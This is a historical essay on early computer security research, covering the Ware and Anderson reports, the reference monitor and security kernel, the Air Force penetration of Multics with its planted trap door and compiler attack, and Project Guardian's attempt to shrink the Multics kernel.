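# Computer security research since 1972 and why insecure systems persist

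## What computer security tries to achieve and how to judge it

Computer security is the branch of computing that deals with people who try to misuse computers by reading or altering information without permission, or by stopping others from using the machine. It became a field of research in the late 1960s, funded largely by the US military. Matt Bishop wrote in his introduction to UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, a collection of sixteen founding documents, that virtually all the important early papers came out of government contracts. The military wanted a computer that could keep secret information from some of its own users.

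### How time-sharing created the problem

Early computers ran jobs in batches. A user handed in punched cards or paper tape, the computer centre ran one person's program after another, and the user came back later for the printout. Security relied mostly on doors and guards. Defence and intelligence agencies kept their batch machines in locked vaults, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). A program could in principle read data the previous one had left on a tape or disk, but this drew little comment at the time, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

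Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people share one computer by switching between their programs so quickly that each person seemed to have the machine to themselves. By 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 users at once, through teletypewriters on the telephone network. Programmers could correct a program at the keyboard instead of waiting hours to learn that it had failed. But different people's programs and data now sat in main memory at the same time, and their owners worked out of sight of each other and of the machine's operators.

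Universities worried mainly that one program would overwrite another by accident. At a conference in April 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, described a harder problem, in which programs "must be considered to be hostile". Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, had opened the session with *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967). Peters pointed out that some of the memory protection then on sale stopped a program from writing outside its own area but still let it read outside it. This kept programs from crashing each other but was no use for keeping secrets. Peters wanted the most sensitive parts of the operating system (the software that runs the machine and shares it among users) kept to a few well-tested pieces. He put the extra cost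 of a properly designed system at no more than about 10 percent.

Multilevel security means that one machine safely serves users with different clearances and handles data with different classifications. This soon became a practical problem. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a defence contractor that proposed to sell commercial customers time on a computer it was using for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense found that it had no policy for such a case. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passenger flights, but used the same aircraft and crews for a few secret missions. Lipner reports that by 1970 the command wanted one set of computers to handle both, with uncleared users connected to them.

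### Six terms

- A *security policy* is the rule that says who may read, change or run what. For example, a user with a Secret clearance may read Secret, Confidential and Unclassified files but no Top Secret ones.
- A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets somebody break the policy. For example, a system guards each file with a four-digit code and sets no limit on guesses.
- An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. For example, a short program tries all 10,000 codes in turn.
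- The *trusted computing base* is everything in a system that must work correctly for the policy to hold. For example, on a time-sharing machine it includes the circuits that check memory limits and the software that sets them.
- *Assurance* is the grounds for believing that a system enforces its policy, as distinct from the features it offers. For example, a code on every file is a feature, and a month of failed attempts by outside specialists to get round the codes is assurance, of a modest kind.
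- *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification. For example, a proof may establish that, whatever name a user types, the login program never writes past the memory set aside for it.

Security features are easy to see and advertise, but customers never see the work that assurance takes. The Orange Book, the Pentagon's later scheme for rating secure products, therefore set separate requirements for features and assurance.

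Calling a system "secure" means little until someone specifies a policy. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) defined a secure system as one that meets the particular specifications meant to ensure security, and concluded that no absolute notion of a secure system exists because many specifications are possible. If a computer keeps all its data confidential but lets anyone shut it down, whether it has failed depends on what its owner required.

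### Why passing tests shows little

Engineers judge a program's reliability by how often it fails in ordinary use, but its security against an attacker depends more on whether a failure exists and how much effort it takes to find. Suppose a routine takes two 32-bit numbers and fails for exactly one pair. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs, so a computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. The routine is practically perfect for a payroll office, but an attacker who has worked out the bad pair from the code can make it fail at will.

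Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, put numbers on the imbalance between the two sides. Suppose a large product has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes on average 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to show itself. An attacker called Paddy can spare 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, has the source code, a large staff and the benefit of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. Paddy's expected haul is

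1,000 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug a year.

By the same calculation, Brian finds 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1 percent. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but those figures do not follow from his own inputs and overstate the defender's chances.) After ten years Brian will have found roughly a tenth of the bugs, and Paddy will have found about ten, most of them unknown to Brian.

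The model is crude. It assumes every bug is equally hard to find, but in practice some are easy and both sides tend to find those first, so a real Brian would do somewhat better. It also lets Paddy use any bug. Anderson answers that objection by noting that if only 1 percent of bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 volunteers, which is still a tiny effort compared with Brian's. He sees more promise in single repairs that remove a whole class of bugs, and in making the security-critical part of the system, the trusted computing base, very small. With the same figures, Paddy would need 100,000 years on average to find the first bug in a trusted computing base that had ten. That number is not a literal prediction, but it explains why so much research has gone into making this part small.

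The standard remedies for unreliability also work less well against an attacker. An aircraft designer who fears that a computer will fail can install three and use the majority result, because separate machines seldom break down at once. *Schneider on Security* points out that an attacker who compromises one copy can probably compromise the others by repeating the attack, so simple replication makes a system more tolerant of faults but not of attacks.

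Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack can show a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Refuting the claim that a precaution is necessary would require observing that some system is secure without it, which is impossible. Security advice of this kind can therefore accumulate without anyone being able to disprove it.

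Formal verification is a partial exception, because a proof covers every input at once, including the bad pair that testing might take 585 years to reach. But it covers only what its specification mentions, and only while its assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings hold. A proof that a program never reads another user's memory does not rule out someone in the street using an antenna to pick up the radio signals that the circuits give off, a leak that worried military engineers as early as the 1960s. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, by changing in response to counterexamples. This seems right for claims about actual machines, though it understates what a proof adds. An attacker facing a proved system has to find a gap in the specification or the assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the program.

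### The Ware report

The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) was the first systematic attempt to say what computers could and could not protect. The board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force under Willis Ware in October 1967, with members from the NSA, the CIA, defence contractors and universities. The task force's report is generally known as the Ware report. Ware (2000) recalled that it stayed classified for nine years.

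The task force distinguished closed environments from open ones. In a closed environment, every user has a clearance and works at a guarded terminal connected by a protected line. In an open environment, some users have no clearance, and their terminals and lines are unprotected. The task force judged that the technology of the day could provide an acceptably secure system in a closed environment, but wrote, "Contemporary technology cannot provide a secure system in an open environment".

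The task force reasoned that nobody could verify that a large program was free of errors, and that operating systems were far too complex to test under every set of conditions. Large software systems also changed often, so any approval soon went out of date. Engineers had no full catalogue of the ways a system could fail, and techniques for certifying one were immature. The task force thought the most serious software risk was probably a loophole that no designer had foreseen, and it warned that attackers might search for such loopholes deliberately. The threat grew with what a user could do, from modest for someone who could only run a few fixed queries to greatest for someone who could write programs in any language or add a new language to the system.

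The task force also did not expect the average commercial product to meet the security needs of classified work soon, because manufacturers had not built security controls into their operating systems. It thought the industry would eventually have to meet those needs.

In the meantime it recommended many safeguards. Processors should have a privileged state that no user's program could enter. The system should label users, terminals and files with their security levels and compare the labels before granting access. It should also wipe memory before giving it to the next program and log refused requests. An installation could serve cleared and uncleared people in turns, but each changeover meant logging everybody off, disconnecting or erasing the classified disks, running blank paper through the printers, and changing or locking up their ribbons.

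The advice on certification shows how close security still was to reliability engineering. Inspectors were to list every component on which security depended, estimate the probability that each would fail, and combine the estimates into a probability of compromise for the whole system. This makes sense for circuits that wear out, but it is hard to say what the probability would refer to when an opponent is actively looking for a loophole. The task force seems to have partly recognized this problem, because it also wanted competent people independent of the designers to try to break into each system.

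Lipner credits the report with a large effect inside the defence world, where it effectively ruled out the system that the Military Airlift Command wanted. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who took up the problem next, was less impressed. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote his view that Ware's panel listed the problems and offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". That is a little unfair, since the report also listed safeguards, but none of them gave the airlift command what it needed.

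### A test of reliable output

Judging what later research achieved requires some standard of success, and the one applied here, under the name *reliable output*, is this reference's own. A field has reliable output if it meets three conditions:

- Prediction: the field can say in advance which attacks a system will resist.
- Repetition: different teams can repeat the result.
- Use: the systems are widely used.

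The test requires a statement made beforehand because a system may be unbroken only because nobody has bothered to attack it. It requires repetition to distinguish a body of knowledge from the talent of one exceptional group. Use is the most debatable of the three criteria, since it depends on prices and customers as well as on science, and a field could fail there even if its theory were entirely sound. The test still includes it because a secure design that stays in the laboratory protects nobody.

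Bridge building passes this test, with loads in place of attacks. An engineer can state before construction how much traffic and wind a bridge will bear. Separate firms can produce sound designs from the same mechanics and published codes, and millions of people cross their bridges every day. The test requires predictions that usually hold, not a perfect record. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate gale in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had not understood how wind could set such a slender deck moving. Engineers then changed how they designed and tested long bridges. The comparison favors bridges, because wind does not deliberately target weak points and nobody expects an ordinary road bridge to survive demolition charges. A bridge's rating holds only for a stated list of loads. A security claim also needs a list of the attacks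 it covers, but an attacker is free to choose one that is not on it.

A time-sharing system of 1970, open to uncleared users, fails on all three counts. On prediction, the Defense Science Board's task force said it was very difficult to quantify the risk of a leak, and difficult to design a system to a level of risk that its builders could demonstrate. On repetition, Ware's covering memorandum described a problem that people had solved "only a few times", and each installation needed its own team of specialists using their best judgment, case by case. Such a system could hardly be used, because Pentagon directives still prohibited resource-sharing systems. The task force wanted that rule changed so that people could gain experience with these systems.

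The closest thing to a counterexample was ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built with Pentagon research money to protect labelled classified files. It ran, and several defence programmes considered adopting it. But Lipner writes that a 1969 review for the Air Force found its risks and limitations too great, and the project ended.

A closed system of the same date does better on prediction, because the task force said that it could resist outside attack and accidental disclosure. But much of that resistance came from clearances, guarded rooms and protected cables, which had also secured the batch machines.

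## The Anderson report of 1972 and its six-year plan

After the Ware report, the Military Airlift Command still lacked the shared computer it wanted, and several other Air Force commands wanted similar systems. Roger Schell inherited the problem in 1971, when he joined the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts, which handled requests for new kinds of computer system. He had just earned a doctorate at MIT in the group developing Multics, a time-sharing system with security as a basic design goal. Lipner recalls that Schell's commanding officer pressed him to get "expert opinion" to support him, so Schell commissioned a panel.

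A panel of ten people met six times between February and September 1972. Edward Glaser, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, chaired it, and his deputy was James P. Anderson, a consultant with his own firm. He is not the Ross Anderson who calculated Paddy's and Brian's chances. The NSA supplied two members. Most of the others came from defence contractors, Case Western and MITRE, a research corporation that advised Schell's division. Lipner, who later criticised the panel, was its MITRE member. The findings appeared that October as Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), two volumes usually known as the Anderson report.

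### What the Air Force wanted

Lipner also ran a working group of staff officers from ten commands. Most of them wanted multilevel computers, and several wanted to admit users with no clearance. Often only a small part of the work was classified. The airlift and logistics commands each estimated that less than 1 percent of their data was classified, according to the second volume of Anderson's study, yet each had to protect its whole system because of it. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted uncleared people at remote terminals to write and run programs on a machine that also held Secret files.

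The wish to let users write their own programs was the hardest to meet, because the Ware report had already ranked such users as the greatest threat. The panel called a hostile user of this kind the "malicious user", partly to avoid arguing over whether he was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee. The panel worried less about accidents. Security staff had said informally that computers leaked secrets by accident less often than people handling paper did.

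In the meantime the commands bought separate computers for separate jobs, ran classified work at night, and cleared everybody to the highest level of data on the machine. The panel estimated that these workarounds cost about $100 million a year. It added $5 million for physical security to the $342 million spent each year on staff and equipment, and estimated that the workarounds raised the cost of an average system by around 40 percent. If the $347 million total already includes that increase, the same work would have cost about $248 million without the workarounds, or $99 million less. The panel's footnote instead describes the last step as taking 40 percent of the total, which would give $139 million. The $342 million also seems to cover all Air Force data processing, whether or not it involved secrets, so the estimate is rough.

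### The reference monitor

The panel wanted to control every use that one part of the system made of another. It called anything active, such as a user or a running program, a subject, and anything a subject could use, such as a file, a device or an area of memory, an object. An access matrix lists subjects down the side and objects across the top, and each cell holds what that subject may do to that object. The panel took the matrix from a 1972 paper by Scott Graham and Peter Denning. Its own example had three subjects and entries such as read, write, update, execute and stop. A matrix for the airlift command, with invented names, might look like this:

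| | Cargo schedule (Unclassified) | Mission file (Secret) | Route calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's program (Secret clearance) | read | read, write | execute |
| Clerk's program (no clearance) | read, write | no access | execute |

A reference monitor checks every attempted use against the matrix. If the clerk's program tries to read the mission file, the monitor blocks it. The clerk may run the route calculator, but while it works for him it has only his rights, so it cannot read the mission file either. The panel insisted that this rule apply to the operating system too, because most successful attacks worked by getting the operating system to do something the user could not do himself.

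The reference monitor is an idea, and the panel set three requirements for any hardware and software that put it into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Any program that is not subject to the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small. It must be small because nobody can know whether the mechanism works in all cases without analyzing it completely. The panel was inconsistent about how much analysis it wanted. In one place it asked for tests whose completeness somebody could assure, in another for exhaustive testing "if necessary", and in a third it equated the requirement with being "capable of being proved to be correct". Exhaustive testing is impractical even for a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers, so in practice the requirement comes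 close to a demand for proof.

The panel illustrated the requirements by applying them to GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell 635 computer. The hardware had a sort of reference monitor, a bounds register that kept a user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call on GCOS to read a file or print something, and most of GCOS ran in a privileged state in which the hardware suspended the bounds check, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS itself could not qualify as the reference monitor because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, the panel cited the number of teams that had already broken in. It thought similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

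Anderson's second volume has an account of one such attack. The operators of a Honeywell 635 knew that programmers were dangerous, so they had taken away assembly language from remote users and removed file handling and subroutines from FORTRAN, a common programming language. The attackers noticed that one FORTRAN jump statement would accept an ordinary number as its destination. They filled a table with machine instructions, entered as data, and jumped into it. Now able to run any code they liked, they asked the file system about users called 0, 1, 2 and so on. GCOS looked these up in its master catalog of users and passwords, using memory that the attackers' program could also read, and did not wipe that memory before handing control back. The operators had removed several dangerous features, and they had no way of knowing which ones were left. (On another system, a copying routine that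 failed to check addresses let a user overwrite part of the operating system.)

The panel proposed gathering all the security functions into one small part of the system, which it called the security kernel. It formally defined the kernel as software only, though later usage often includes the hardware that the kernel depends on. Checking every reference in software would be slow, so the panel favoured machines with descriptors. These are words in memory that specify what a program may do with a given area, and the hardware consults them at each reference. With descriptors, most of the operating system could run with the rights of whichever user it was serving, and only the kernel would need complete analysis. The panel's first choice was Honeywell's Multics machine, and the panel was wary of the Burroughs 6700 because it left some descriptors where users' programs could reach them.

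Accounts differ on who came up with the reference monitor and the security kernel. MacKenzie and Pottinger credit Schell with both. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014), Schell credits the panel with defining the reference monitor. The panel traced the idea to Butler Lampson, Graham, Denning and others. If MacKenzie and Pottinger are right, the outside experts were largely endorsing their sponsor's own proposal, and they also recommended the system he had worked on as a student. The argument from GCOS holds either way, but the panel's agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be.

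### The plan

The main stream of work had a simple order. Researchers would first write a model, meaning a formal statement of what a secure system must do, and show that any system obeying it would be secure. They would then design a kernel to match the model, put the kernel on a real machine, and adapt the prototype for one Air Force customer. The panel budgeted by fiscal year, in millions of dollars:

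| | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.15 | 0.15 | | | | | 0.30 |
| Kernel design | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | 0.35 |
| Studies of alternatives | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | | | | 0.35 |
| Prototype | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 7.00 |
| Total | 0.70 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 8.00 |

Half of the $8 million was for computer time. Other items, including encrypted terminals, interim fixes for existing systems and longer-range research, brought the programme's total to about $29.6 million.

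The whole argument for a kernel depended on certifying it, which was the step the panel knew least about how to do. The amounts set aside for this look small, at $300,000 to certify the finished kernel and about $1 million in the research budget for certification techniques. Yet the panel acknowledged that nobody had proved a program longer than a few hundred lines correct, and that even a minimal security system would be ten to a hundred times larger. It expected other government agencies to pay for much of the missing research.

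The plan's $8 million cost was about what the Air Force was supposedly losing every month, but the savings would come only when commands replaced their computers. The panel wrote in the second volume that even if a fully certified system were already available, replacing the existing machines and their applications would not be feasible, then or at any time in the foreseeable future. The prototype alone could not have recovered much of the $100 million supposedly lost each year.

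### What it cost to break in

The panel also compared what the Air Force would pay for each kind of improvement with what an enemy would pay to defeat it.

| Condition of the system | Cost to the Air Force, per system | Cost to a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of the operating system rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–$250,000 |
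| Complete redesign | $10 million | "blocked" |

The panel based the first two attack costs on experience. Someone who knew the system needed a month of work or less, and under $1,000 of computer time, to find and use a flaw. After repairs, the panel allowed three months of work at $2,000 a month, plus $2,000 of computer time. So $500,000 of repairs added $5,000 to the cost of an attack. The panel didn't explain how it calculated the third row, and it gave the upper figure as $200,000 in its text but $250,000 in its table. "Blocked" was a prediction about a kind of system that nobody had built yet.

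The estimate for repairs rests on one case. After a team broke into a large system, which the panel did not name, the user and the manufacturer spent six months repairing it. They made over 250 changes to the operating system, and the repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort. One case does not show how repairs usually turn out, and the panel did not explain whether the second team used a flaw that the repairers had missed or one that they had introduced. Still, the panel allowed three months for an attack on a repaired system, which was much more favorable to patching than its own evidence required.

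The repairers also could not have known when they were finished, because even a failed attack would not have shown that the system was secure. The panel added that an attack team's results depend on its members and that, as far as the panel knew, no team had ever failed.

### Can security be added afterwards?

The panel held that a system could be secure only if its designers had planned for security from the start. Its main reason was that, without a model, designers add checks wherever they happen to think of them, and nobody can tell whether any are missing. The hardware of the day made things worse, because on a machine with only two states, privileged and unprivileged, even a minor service routine that needed a user's data had to run with access to everything.

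This is persuasive about GCOS, but the panel did not apply the rule strictly. Its own proposed prototype was Multics, an existing system, with a new kernel and the rest of the software reorganized around it. The important factor seems to have been whether the underlying machine could already control each reference. Multics could, for reasons the panel said were "not entirely" about security. The most controversial item the members discussed was whether rewriting parts of an ordinary system was worth trying. They agreed to recommend a feasibility study, but admitted they expected it to show that the work was neither economically nor technically feasible.

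The panel called patching futile only "for achieving multilevel security" without a better technical foundation, and it had in mind attackers who could write their own programs. It was fairly optimistic about systems that only answered queries, where it thought a software reference monitor on existing machines could work if the staff who built and maintained the system had security clearances. The remaining danger in those systems was a trap door, a hidden way in planted on purpose. The panel knew of no trap doors in commercial software, but it noted that installations accepted manufacturers' updates without question, so an enemy who could tamper with an update could plant one.

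A kernel would not deal with every threat. The panel left out user identification, physical security, communications and hardware faults because it judged that existing methods covered them or that they mattered little. It also described the Trojan horse, an attack that Daniel Edwards, a panel member from the NSA, had identified. An enemy offers a useful program, such as a text editor, which secretly copies the user's files to a place where the enemy can read them. An access matrix does not necessarily stop this, because the user may be entitled to read the original file and write to the one that receives the copy. The panel treated the attack as a failure of the procedures for accepting programs. It left the modellers to work out how military classification rules would limit what a program could do with data it had legitimately read.

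### Who would build it

The prototype budget ended with $400,000 for procurement specifications. Writing more than forty years later, Lipner was struck by how little he and his colleagues had said about computer makers that sold to a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many. The panel had assumed that, as was usual for government technology projects at the time, research would lead to a specification, the government would ask for proposals, and capable suppliers would respond.

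The panel said existing systems were weak because their designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of the customers were. It did not ask why the manufacturers would then want to spend around $10 million redesigning each type of system for the military. It also knew that IBM had announced it would spend $40 million on security over five years, five times the panel's main budget, and that the money seemed to be going into improving an existing IBM product.

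The panel had warned that without Air Force money there was "little hope that spontaneous efforts will provide the technology needed". Lipner writes that some senior people in the Air Force instead thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, which is largely why headquarters never fully funded Project Guardian, the attempt to give Multics a security kernel. The project had ended by 1976, two years before the end of the panel's schedule.

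## Multics, and the Air Force team that broke into it

Project Guardian set out to improve Multics, which was already harder to break into than its competitors. MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric had begun work on Multics in the mid-1960s, and Honeywell took over the project when it bought General Electric's computer business in 1970. The designers wanted a "computer utility", a large machine on which many customers, some of them rivals, would buy time. They therefore planned from the start to protect users from each other, but not from spies. *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by Van Vleck, one of the designers, quotes a 1965 paper in which they wrote that Multics was not meant to withstand "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage".

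### How Multics protected itself

Multics divided memory into segments, and each file was a segment. A program referred to a word by its segment number and its position within that segment. Each segment in use had a descriptor, which held the segment's length and the program's rights to read, write or execute it. If a segment had 1,000 words and a program tried to access word 1,005, the processor stopped the program. A program could not reach the next segment by going past the end of one, because an overflow in the position could not carry into the segment number.

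Each file also had an access control list, which named its permitted users and what each could do with it. The supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, checked this list before giving a program a descriptor for the file. The list corresponded to one column in the Anderson panel's access matrix.

Rings, which were numbered levels of privilege, protected the system itself. The supervisor ran in ring 0 and ordinary programs in ring 4. A program could call into a more privileged ring only at entry points that the designers had opened. In *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (1977), Schroeder, Clark and colleagues counted about 1,200 entry points in the supervisor, of which users could call 157.

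The designers wrote most of Multics in PL/I, a high-level language, when most operating systems were still in assembly language. PL/I helped prevent buffer overruns, in which a program copies too much data into an area of memory and overwrites what lies beyond it. Suppose a login program sets aside 8 characters for a name and somebody types 200. In C, the language of Unix, a string has no declared length, and programs find its end by looking for a zero byte, so a simple copying routine writes all 200 characters. A PL/I string has a maximum length, and the compiled code cuts the name off at 8. Karger and Schell wrote in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that it takes very hard work to create an overrun in PL/I or to avoid one in C.

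Two other features limited the damage if an overrun happened. Multics marked data as non-executable, so an attacker could not send in machine instructions as data and jump to them, as the attackers of GCOS had done. Its stack, where programs keep temporary data and the addresses they will return to, grew upward, so an overrun there ran into unused space instead of overwriting the program's own return address. By 2002, buffer overruns were among the most common ways to break into computers, but Karger and Schell found essentially none in the published history of Multics flaws.

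### The 1974 evaluation

Schell's division had identified Multics as a candidate for the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, and the Air Force proposed research to strengthen it. Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. Schell and Paul Karger, a lieutenant who had worked on Multics as an MIT undergraduate, then set out to show that it was not. They published their results in June 1974 as *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*.

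Karger and Schell were not neutral, since Schell already wanted a security kernel, but they supported their case with working break-ins, which are good evidence whatever the motive. A rumor also spread that they had succeeded only through inside access. They replied that they had left the Multics team months before anyone thought of the evaluation, and that they used no privileged accounts on the two systems they attacked, at MIT and at Honeywell's site in Phoenix. The Air Force bought time on both, as other customers did, and any user at MIT could read the source code. Their one unusual advantage was a third Multics system at an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, where they could debug an attack before trying it on MIT's.

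Finding the hardware flaw took the most machine time. The team wrote a program called the subverter that kept attempting forbidden operations in case a failing component let one through. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year, and no security component failed. But the work exposed a design error in the Honeywell 645, the processor that Multics then used. One instruction made the processor carry out another instruction stored elsewhere, and if a program arranged the pieces in exactly the right places, the processor skipped the access check. Honeywell told the team informally that engineers had introduced the error in a modification to MIT's machine and then made the same change at every other site.

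The main software flaw concerned arguments, the values that a program passes when it calls another. A user's program might call the supervisor and supply an address for the answer. The supervisor can write anywhere, so it must first check that the caller is allowed to write there. On the 645, software did this check. The team found an obsolete entry point, left over from a student's thesis, that handled its arguments incorrectly. They used it to make the supervisor overwrite part of itself, and then installed a tool that could read any file and change any location in memory.

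After that, they attacked the procedures that the system's managers relied on. They copied MIT's password file. Multics scrambled each password by squaring it as a number and discarding some of the digits, but this left only a few hundred possibilities to try for each one. The managers could check for tampering by looking at when each file had last changed, so the team reset the dates. They also made the operator's console print a passage from a Honeywell press release, which claimed incorrectly that the Air Force had found some problems, that Honeywell had fixed them all, and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics.

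Karger and Schell concluded in 1974 that Multics was not certifiably secure and could not serve users without a clearance. They still judged its design significantly better than that of other systems. They thought it could hold Secret and Top Secret data together if every user had at least a Secret clearance. They also considered it a good base for a certifiable system.

### Why planted code worried them most

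Each of these flaws had an obvious repair, so the team also tested what an attacker could leave behind. They planted a trap door in MIT's 645 system that opened only for a particular key. It went no further because Honeywell was about to replace the 645. They put another into the development system for its successor, the 6180, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon, where the team confirmed it had arrived. They had made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when people auditing General Motors' Multics system noticed an odd error message.

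A trap door that opens only for a particular key is like a routine that fails for just one pair of 32-bit numbers. Testers have almost no chance of hitting the key by accident, and a hired team of attackers has little more. Anyone can come across an ordinary bug, and it is gone once the manufacturer repairs it, but planted code remains after the flaw used to insert it has been repaired. The manufacturer's own updates may also carry it to every customer.

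The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code, so that the Air Force could recompile the system and get rid of any code that somebody had planted only in the compiled version. Karger and Schell pointed out in 1974 that an attacker could defeat this by corrupting the PL/I compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions:

1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One plants a trap door whenever the compiler processes the operating system. The other puts both pieces back whenever the compiler processes its own source.
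2. He compiles this source once, which gives him a corrupted compiler.
3. He restores the original source.
4. From then on, the corrupted compiler reproduces itself from clean source and plants the trap door in a clean operating system.

An inspector could read every line of both sources and find nothing wrong. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, later built such a trap door into an early version of Unix and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

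The threat of planted code was also their main argument for a kernel. If attackers may have altered any part of a system, its owners must be able to examine everything that could break the policy, which is at least conceivable with a small kernel. The compiler attack makes the job larger, since the owners must also control the tools that build the kernel and how it is delivered to them.

Karger and Schell argued in 2002 that all their predictions about malicious software had come true. One of their examples, a false update sent by e-mail, tricks the user without compromising the manufacturer. Easter eggs, the jokes that programmers hide in products without permission, are harmless but support the argument better, because they show unauthorized code with a secret trigger getting through a company's own testing.

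### Repairs and the Pentagon's version

The 6180 enforced the rings in hardware and automatically checked addresses that a caller passed to the supervisor. This stopped the kind of attack that had worked through the obsolete entry point, but a related attack was still possible. If the supervisor checked a value in the user's memory and then read it again to use it, another of the user's programs could change the value in between. MIT researchers who searched the supervisor for such errors in 1973 found at least eight that an attacker could exploit. The fix was to copy every argument into protected memory before checking it.

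Honeywell also added mandatory access control, in which the system sets access rules from labels and users cannot relax them. The Access Isolation Mechanism gave each file a classification and each user's process a clearance. A process could not read above its clearance or write information from a higher level into a lower one. The second rule limited the Trojan horse, a problem the Anderson panel had left to the modellers, because a text editor working on a Secret file could no longer copy it to an unclassified one. Information could still leak through covert channels, which are side effects of the system that nobody meant to carry messages. A developer later wrote a program that used one to pass data from Top Secret to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, about ten characters a second on a teletypewriter.

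The Air Force wanted an ordinary commercial product, which would be cheaper and would benefit from improvements made for other customers. Honeywell therefore included the controls in every copy of Multics, with all users and data set to the lowest level. Karger and Schell thought this was important because application programmers had to make their programs work under the controls. Other manufacturers sold similar controls as an option, and many application programmers didn't know they existed. According to Van Vleck, the Pentagon centre eventually had six Multics machines, two of which held data at more than one level. Everyone who used the machines with classified data had a clearance.

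In 1985 Multics received a B2 rating, the third highest in the Orange Book's scheme. Evaluators working for the government had spent February to July 1984 trying to break in. They listed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. Most of the confirmed flaws were not exploitable, but five let a logged-in user take over the system. Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist on the team, recalls in Van Vleck's history that he had been "highly confident" they would find nothing serious. He wrote the first successful attack on the evening after the first day's discussion. In all, the team spent one to two person-years on the search.

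Sibert saw the five as programming errors rather than design flaws, and Honeywell fixed them. One of them weakens the claims about PL/I. A supervisor routine took a ring number from the user and used it as an index into a table after checking only that it was not too low, so the user could write data beyond the end of the table. PL/I handled strings safely by default, but array indexes were safe only if the programmer or the compiler checked them.

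### Project Guardian

These repairs left the supervisor as large as ever. In 1974 the code that could break security was about 54,000 lines long, and Schroeder and colleagues estimated that a hundred or more programmers had worked on it. An auditor would have had to understand all of it without a precise statement of what to look for. Project Guardian, a joint effort by Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force, was meant to produce a smaller kernel and a formal specification, which the researchers would check against a MITRE model of the military classification rules.

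The MIT group looked for code that did not need privilege, and moved it out. The best example was the Answering Service, which handled logins and accounting. Fewer than 1,000 of its 10,000 lines had to stay in the kernel. The estimated savings, in lines of source code, were:

| Change | Lines saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answering Service | 9,000 | trial version |
| Use of PL/I throughout | 8,000 | mostly estimate |
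| Network handling | 6,000 | estimate |
| Linking of programs | 2,000 | trial version |
| System start-up | 2,000 | estimate |
| File naming | 1,000 | trial version |
| Total | 28,000 | |

About 26,000 lines would have remained. The saving from PL/I is also smaller than it looks, because rewriting assembly language in PL/I halved the number of source lines but more than doubled the number of machine instructions.

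The group also removed circular dependencies among the parts that stayed. The code that moved data between memory and disk relied on the code that shared out the processor, which relied on the memory code to store its records. Nobody could show that either worked without assuming that the other did. The new design split the processor-sharing code into two layers, and the lower one kept its records permanently in main memory. Auditors could then verify the modules one at a time, from the bottom up.

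Even so, 26,000 lines was far more than the few hundred that anyone had proved correct when the Anderson panel met. Schroeder and colleagues said it would not be possible to formally verify a system of that size for the foreseeable future. They proposed to prove what they could, have at least two expert teams try to understand every statement, put the system into use, and have another team try to break in. This would have been a much better audit than any operating system had received, but not the complete analysis the panel had asked for.

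None of the simplifications reached the product, and accounts differ on how much a kernel would have slowed Multics. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that a secure system "need have no performance penalty", though they had never finished the trial of the two-layer design, and parts of their new memory software ran at half the old speed. Van Vleck writes that the prototypes seemed likely to slow the system noticeably, and that Honeywell's developers lacked the resources to fix this.

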